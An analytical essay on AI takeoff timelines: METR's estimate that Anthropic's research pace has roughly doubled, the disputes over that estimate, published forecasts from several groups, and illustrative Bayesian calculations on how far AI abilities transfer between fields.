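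The 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores since October 2025 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes some private benchmarks. METR also considered non-public evidence and judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and that almost every version gave a figure near two. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

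The cause of the acceleration was harder to identify. METR is confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thinks they can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also suggests AI is the cause, because scores began to climb faster at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase in pace, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, instead of 2 times.

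AI probably contributed less earlier in the year. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the previous trend, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the company as saying it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. METR likewise thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would halt progress within the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. A doubled pace also doesn't by itself show that Anthropic has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

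Anthropic's redactions mean that outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

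### Why Anthropic's own estimates were lower

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, the company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two and concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. Its later estimates rose slightly, from at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

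Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. The estimates conflict less than they seem to because they come from successive versions of the same curve, and METR's 95% confidence interval, which starts at 1.5, includes 1.7.

Adding a few models matters a great deal when the threshold is exactly two, and a slope that depends partly on the latest models can't yet show that the faster pace will last. But Anthropic has since changed its position. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's latest filing for its stock market listing says the company has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

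### Other explanations for the rising scores

Ord reads the benchmark scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz replies that a single jump could explain the public models' scores, but that the unreleased models' scores have kept rising at the faster rate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. That is a fair point about METR's reasons, but outsiders can't use the redacted evidence to judge whether progress is 1.4 or 2 times as fast.

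Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Naam converted the Mythos Preview score to Epoch's public index and found that it broke the trend for Claude models but not the trend for the industry. In Naam's analysis, Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. METR considers this explanation possible, and also that Anthropic's earlier models were less tuned to the benchmarks than competing models. According to 80,000 Hours, Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

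The index focuses on tasks that are easy to score, so it could overstate progress on messier work. It can also miss important gains. METR points out that Anthropic's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. A model that already answers nearly every question on a test can barely raise its score, however much better it gets at research.

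### What researchers report about their own work

Anthropic's staff describe far larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls on Slack in October, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and individual productivity differs from the company's rate of progress.

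A simple calculation shows how both figures could be roughly right. If AI makes a share s of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall pace = 1 / (1 − s + s/12)

The pace doubles when the share s is about 0.55. At that share, the earlier sixfold gain would already have raised the pace 1.8-fold, and even an infinite gain would raise it only 2.2-fold. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real share, and it probably rises as models improve. But the example shows why a doubling of reported productivity may barely change how fast the next model arrives.

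Self-reports of time saved can also overstate AI's value, because people use AI for extra tasks that they would not otherwise have bothered with. A researcher who asks an agent for ten additional charts that would have taken a day to make by hand could truthfully report saving a day, even if the charts were worth only ten minutes of work. To separate speed from value, METR (2026) asked technical workers about both. The 349 respondents typically reported that AI had raised the value of their work 1.4-fold to 2-fold, and METR suspects that even this is too high.

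METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, finding that the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions. Controlled experiments avoid many of these problems, but they quickly go out of date. In METR's trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, those who used AI took 19% longer to finish their tasks. By February 2026, AI use was so widespread that it biased the selection of participants in a second study, which METR had to redesign.

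Interviews are more useful for learning how researchers use AI. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helps people with their work and shows only early signs of making major contributions on its own. One described finding very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. This is close to what Patel predicts, since being able to try many ideas partly makes up for not knowing in advance which is best. People still supplied the ideas in that account, and according to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone.

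### Research tasks inside the companies

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the company's index of AI-led research. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude's share of the work could also be very different from its share of the progress, since a company could give AI hundreds of routine experiments while people still make the decision that determines whether those experiments are useful.

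OpenAI's report from September shows a similar surge in use. The heaviest 10% of users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 worth by the end of August, according to Patel. Spending measures how much researchers rely on agents, but not how much the agents accomplish. OpenAI also said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

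Naam considers data of this kind a better guide than benchmarks. In November, he compared OpenAI's records of real research tasks with extrapolations of METR's time horizons and with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either projection. His analysis hardly covers Anthropic, which has not published comparable data.

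Naam is right that success on benchmarks overstates what agents can reliably do in real research projects. His data are less suited to measuring growth, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. When a new model succeeds at the old tasks, people tend to give it vaguer or more difficult ones of the same length, which can limit growth in the measured horizon even as the model improves. Testing every new model on the same set of old research tasks would avoid this problem. Slow horizon growth at OpenAI is also compatible with a faster pace of research at Anthropic, since agents that often fail can still speed up research if their failures are easy to spot.

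*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tests research judgement more directly. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished research papers and asked the papers' authors to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a question. Still, the result fits METR's finding in November that the AI evaluations its agents designed were not useful. In both studies, the agents could carry out the work, but experts did not consider the results worth having.

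Such failures limit automation less while people choose the questions and discard the bad results. The agents can run a hundred experiments overnight, and a researcher needs to find only one worth pursuing. But a researcher who spends half an hour reading the results of each experiment would need more than a working week to get through them all. As the agents get faster, a company would have to rely more on automatic metrics to decide which results people see, or train models whose judgement it can trust.

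## From this uncertainty to dates and probabilities

Anyone who puts a date on a broad takeoff has to assume something about how far abilities transfer. Some forecasters state the assumption, but more often they leave it implicit in a definition or a rough conversion. This helps explain why published dates for AI that outperforms skilled people at nearly all intellectual work range from 2027 to around 2050.

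### The AI Futures Project

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, coding agents speed up AI research so much that AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario leaves only months for abilities outside AI research to catch up.

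The group's later model, which it describes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), has three stages:

1. AI becomes able to replace a company's entire coding staff. The date comes from extending METR's time horizons, with adjustments for slower growth in compute and for AI's own contribution.
2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions and learning from experiments, until it makes all human AI researchers obsolete. The group calls such a system a superhuman AI researcher.
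3. These systems improve AI software until they reach the limits of intelligence or run short of compute.

The model simulates abilities in AI research and then converts them into general abilities, a conversion the group calls very rough. It also assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used his judgement to correct for such gaps. He moved his median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, citing data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. But he raised the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version with eight parameters that put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

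By August, the group was less happy with time horizons as a starting point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows how long a horizon would be needed to replace a coding staff, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It adds revenue and the speed-up that AI gives software engineers as measures of real use. These depend less on transfer from benchmarks, because customers and engineers also value work that no program can score. However, the speed-up measure still covers only coding.

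METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts sharply. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, it implies that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They used several methods:

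| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each benchmark index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's work AI automates | late 2027 |
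| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity | mid-2028 |

The similar dates are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. The key input is also uncertain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

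None of these methods measures transfer to other fields. Yet the forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Suppose someone gives the superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and the broader system a 50% chance. If the first has to come before the second, these forecasts imply a 71% chance (50/70) that a superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 would be followed by the broader system by the end of that year. A long period of narrow progress would then be unlikely.

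### Patel, the expert panel and slower views

Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or possibly as early as 2027. He offers no probabilities or formal model. He assumes that new learning algorithms will be general, and cites reasoning models as support. Developers first got these models working on school mathematics and simple programming, and they are now useful in many fields. This is good evidence that the method is general, but weaker evidence that skills transfer between fields, because developers also trained the models directly on other kinds of work.

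The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports much later dates. In April and May 2026, it surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The experts' median chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 was 80%. If AGI arrives by then, their median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%). Transfer matters to these forecasts because the survey's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation that AI masters.

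Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is more interested in when AI will change the economy. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he distinguishes between better models, useful products, early adoption and the reorganization of work, and expects the last to take decades. Factory owners took 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to rearrange their factories around it. Narayanan accepts that recursive self-improvement could break this pattern, but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

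Other sceptics doubt that the research loop will run so fast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, expects the scenario's events to come much later, because real-world experiments can take months or years. Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply a much smaller shortfall, with each gain in capability having to help research about 1.7 times as much as it does now.

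### Dates for different events

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI makes all human AI researchers obsolete | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Kwa | AI automates 99% of AI research | about 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
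| Narayanan | Organizations have reorganized work around AI | decades |

Most of these dates cannot be compared directly. Patel and Narayanan could both be right if AI matched every expert by 2030 and hospitals and law firms took until 2050 to reorganize. Patel and the expert panel forecast more similar things, so their 20-year difference reflects a real disagreement. Some of the gap may exist because the panel answered before GPT-6 and METR's report came out.

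Other warnings concern events that AI could contribute to without having broad ability. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, as seeing a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months.

Forecast dates depend on the definition of AGI, even within one survey. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. People who use the same definition can also interpret the same evidence differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

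### Why one median hides the disagreement

Suppose a forecaster considers three cases. In the first, abilities transfer broadly. In the second, they transfer narrowly, so AI automates AI research long before it masters most other work. In the third, current methods reach a plateau, and both milestones have to wait for a new learning algorithm. The dates and weights here are invented, with one date per milestone to keep the example simple:

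| Case | Weight | AI automates AI research | AI matches experts in nearly every field | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad transfer | 35% | 2028 | 2029 | 1 |
| Narrow transfer | 45% | 2028 | 2038 | 10 |
| New algorithm needed | 20% | 2035 | 2036 | 1 |

The forecaster gives a 55% chance to a one-year takeoff and a 45% chance to a ten-year takeoff. The median date is 2028 for automated AI research and 2036 for expert-level ability in nearly every field. Someone who saw only these medians would expect an eight-year takeoff, which happens in none of the cases. The 2036 median also comes from the least likely case. A government that planned for eight years of gradual change would probably be badly unprepared for a one-year takeoff.

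### A worked example

In reality, each case could lead to a fast or a slow takeoff. The calculation below estimates the chance of a fast, broad takeoff, meaning that AI matches the best experts in nearly every field within two years of automating AI research. Its inputs are again illustrative.

| Case | Weight | Chance of a fast, broad takeoff in this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad transfer | 35% | 60% | 21.0% |
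| Narrow transfer | 45% | 15% | 6.75% |
| New algorithm needed | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |
| Total | 100% | | about 36% |

Even if training transfers broadly, the chance of a fast takeoff is well below 100%, because a shortage of compute could hold back automated AI research. If training transfers only narrowly, the chance is still above zero, because automated researchers might quickly find an algorithm that learns new jobs from few examples. If automating AI research requires a new algorithm, that algorithm may well learn other work efficiently too, though slow real-world feedback could still delay this.

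The 36% is not tied to a date. A forecaster who saw a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2027 would halve it, giving an 18% chance that automation arrives by then and leads to a fast, broad takeoff. (This treats the date and the case as independent, which is a simplification.)

#### Updating on new evidence

AI's forecasting ability could provide useful evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialized AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to learn from because only one of the possible results happens. The Forecasting Research Institute expects better measurements in a few months.

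Suppose the institute finds that AI has become nearly as good at conditional questions as at ordinary ones, and that this result is twice as likely under broad transfer as in either of the other cases. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on broad transfer by two and then rescales all three weights to add up to 100%:

0.35 × 2 = 0.70, and 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 1.35

The new weights are 52%, 33% and 15%, and the chance of a fast, broad takeoff rises to 42%. The increase is small because the result could also occur under narrow transfer, for instance if developers had trained their systems on conditional questions.

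#### Which inputs matter most

| Change of 10 percentage points | Change in the result |
|---|---|
| Chance of a fast, broad takeoff under narrow transfer | 4.5 points |
| Weight moved from narrow to broad transfer | 4.5 points |
| Chance of a fast, broad takeoff under broad transfer | 3.5 points |
| Weight moved from narrow transfer to a new algorithm | 2.5 points |
| Chance of a fast, broad takeoff if a new algorithm is needed | 2 points |
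| Weight moved from a new algorithm to broad transfer | 2 points |

The chance of a fast, broad takeoff under narrow transfer deserves more attention than it gets. If researchers showed that a new algorithm could learn an unfamiliar job from as few examples as a human trainee needs, a forecaster might raise that chance from 15% to 40%. The total probability would then rise to 47%, even with the same weights.

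### Observations that would separate the cases

The next table gives an illustrative chance of making each observation by the end of 2027 in each case. The last column gives the result of applying Bayes' rule to each observation separately, starting from a prior of 36%.

| Observation | Broad transfer | Narrow transfer | New algorithm needed | Chance of a fast, broad takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
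| A model excels at a whole kind of work that its developer left out of training | 60% | 15% | 15% | 48% |
| Time horizons on checkable tasks keep doubling about every four months | 80% | 80% | 30% | 35% |
| Scores on checkable tasks stall for a year while compute keeps growing | 5% | 10% | 40% | 35% |
| Experts still reject most research projects that AI designs | 20% | 60% | 60% | 28% |

Broad transfer roughly means that a model excels at work it wasn't trained on. If transfer were narrow, a model could do this only by luck or because the work resembled its training tasks in a way people had overlooked, so seeing it would be strong evidence of broad transfer.

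Time horizons get far more attention, but they hardly change the chance that takeoff is fast and broad once it starts. Steady growth in them is evidence against needing a new algorithm, but it is equally likely whether transfer is broad or narrow. A stall would also barely change that chance. It would, however, make a new algorithm much more likely to be necessary, so it should move the forecast date a long way.

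Experts' verdicts on AI-designed research are more informative. With broad transfer, practice on checkable tasks should improve research judgement too, so continued rejection of that research would be surprising, much more so than in the other cases. The table still gives it a 20% chance under broad transfer because the experts could be biased towards their own approaches.

The contrast between mathematics and writing is a weaker example of the same kind. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and that AI remains remarkably bad at writing. This gap at one moment could exist in any of the three cases. Narrow transfer becomes more likely if models keep improving at mathematics over several generations but not at writing.

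These observations overlap, so a forecaster who makes several of them should not multiply their effects as if they were independent.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Past forecasters often underestimated progress, especially in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's 2020 report and Davidson's 2023 model came close on spending and the price of compute. But algorithmic efficiency grew about 200% a year instead of the forecast 30%. Over five years, that difference makes effective compute about 65 times as large as predicted. With newer data, Davidson's model puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2040.

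Expert panels made a similar mistake about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, and the August update put it at 70–90%. After METR's report, the group judged that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

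The 65% grade relied mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts points out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI was then speeding up research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. The forecasters reply that AI companies' revenue has since exceeded the scenario's projection. That is evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show which kinds of work AI does well.

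AI progress has at different times been slower and faster than Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected. He had seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. He then expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which according to Mowshowitz is well below METR's later estimate. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's still unresolved forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance.

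This record is a good reason to expect fast progress on checkable tasks and to distrust experts who predict that a particular benchmark will last for decades. It is much weaker evidence about other work, because people can grade a forecast only against something they can measure. Progress on the two kinds of work can differ. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected in his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, but the wave of AI propaganda he predicted had not appeared by April 2025.

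One of Greenblatt's errors was to underestimate how far AI would get on easily checked tasks, and therefore how uneven progress would be. He expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but Redwood Research now estimates that they are about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, time horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's suite, so the horizon on easily checked tasks is roughly 40 to 60 times as long as on the companies' ordinary work.
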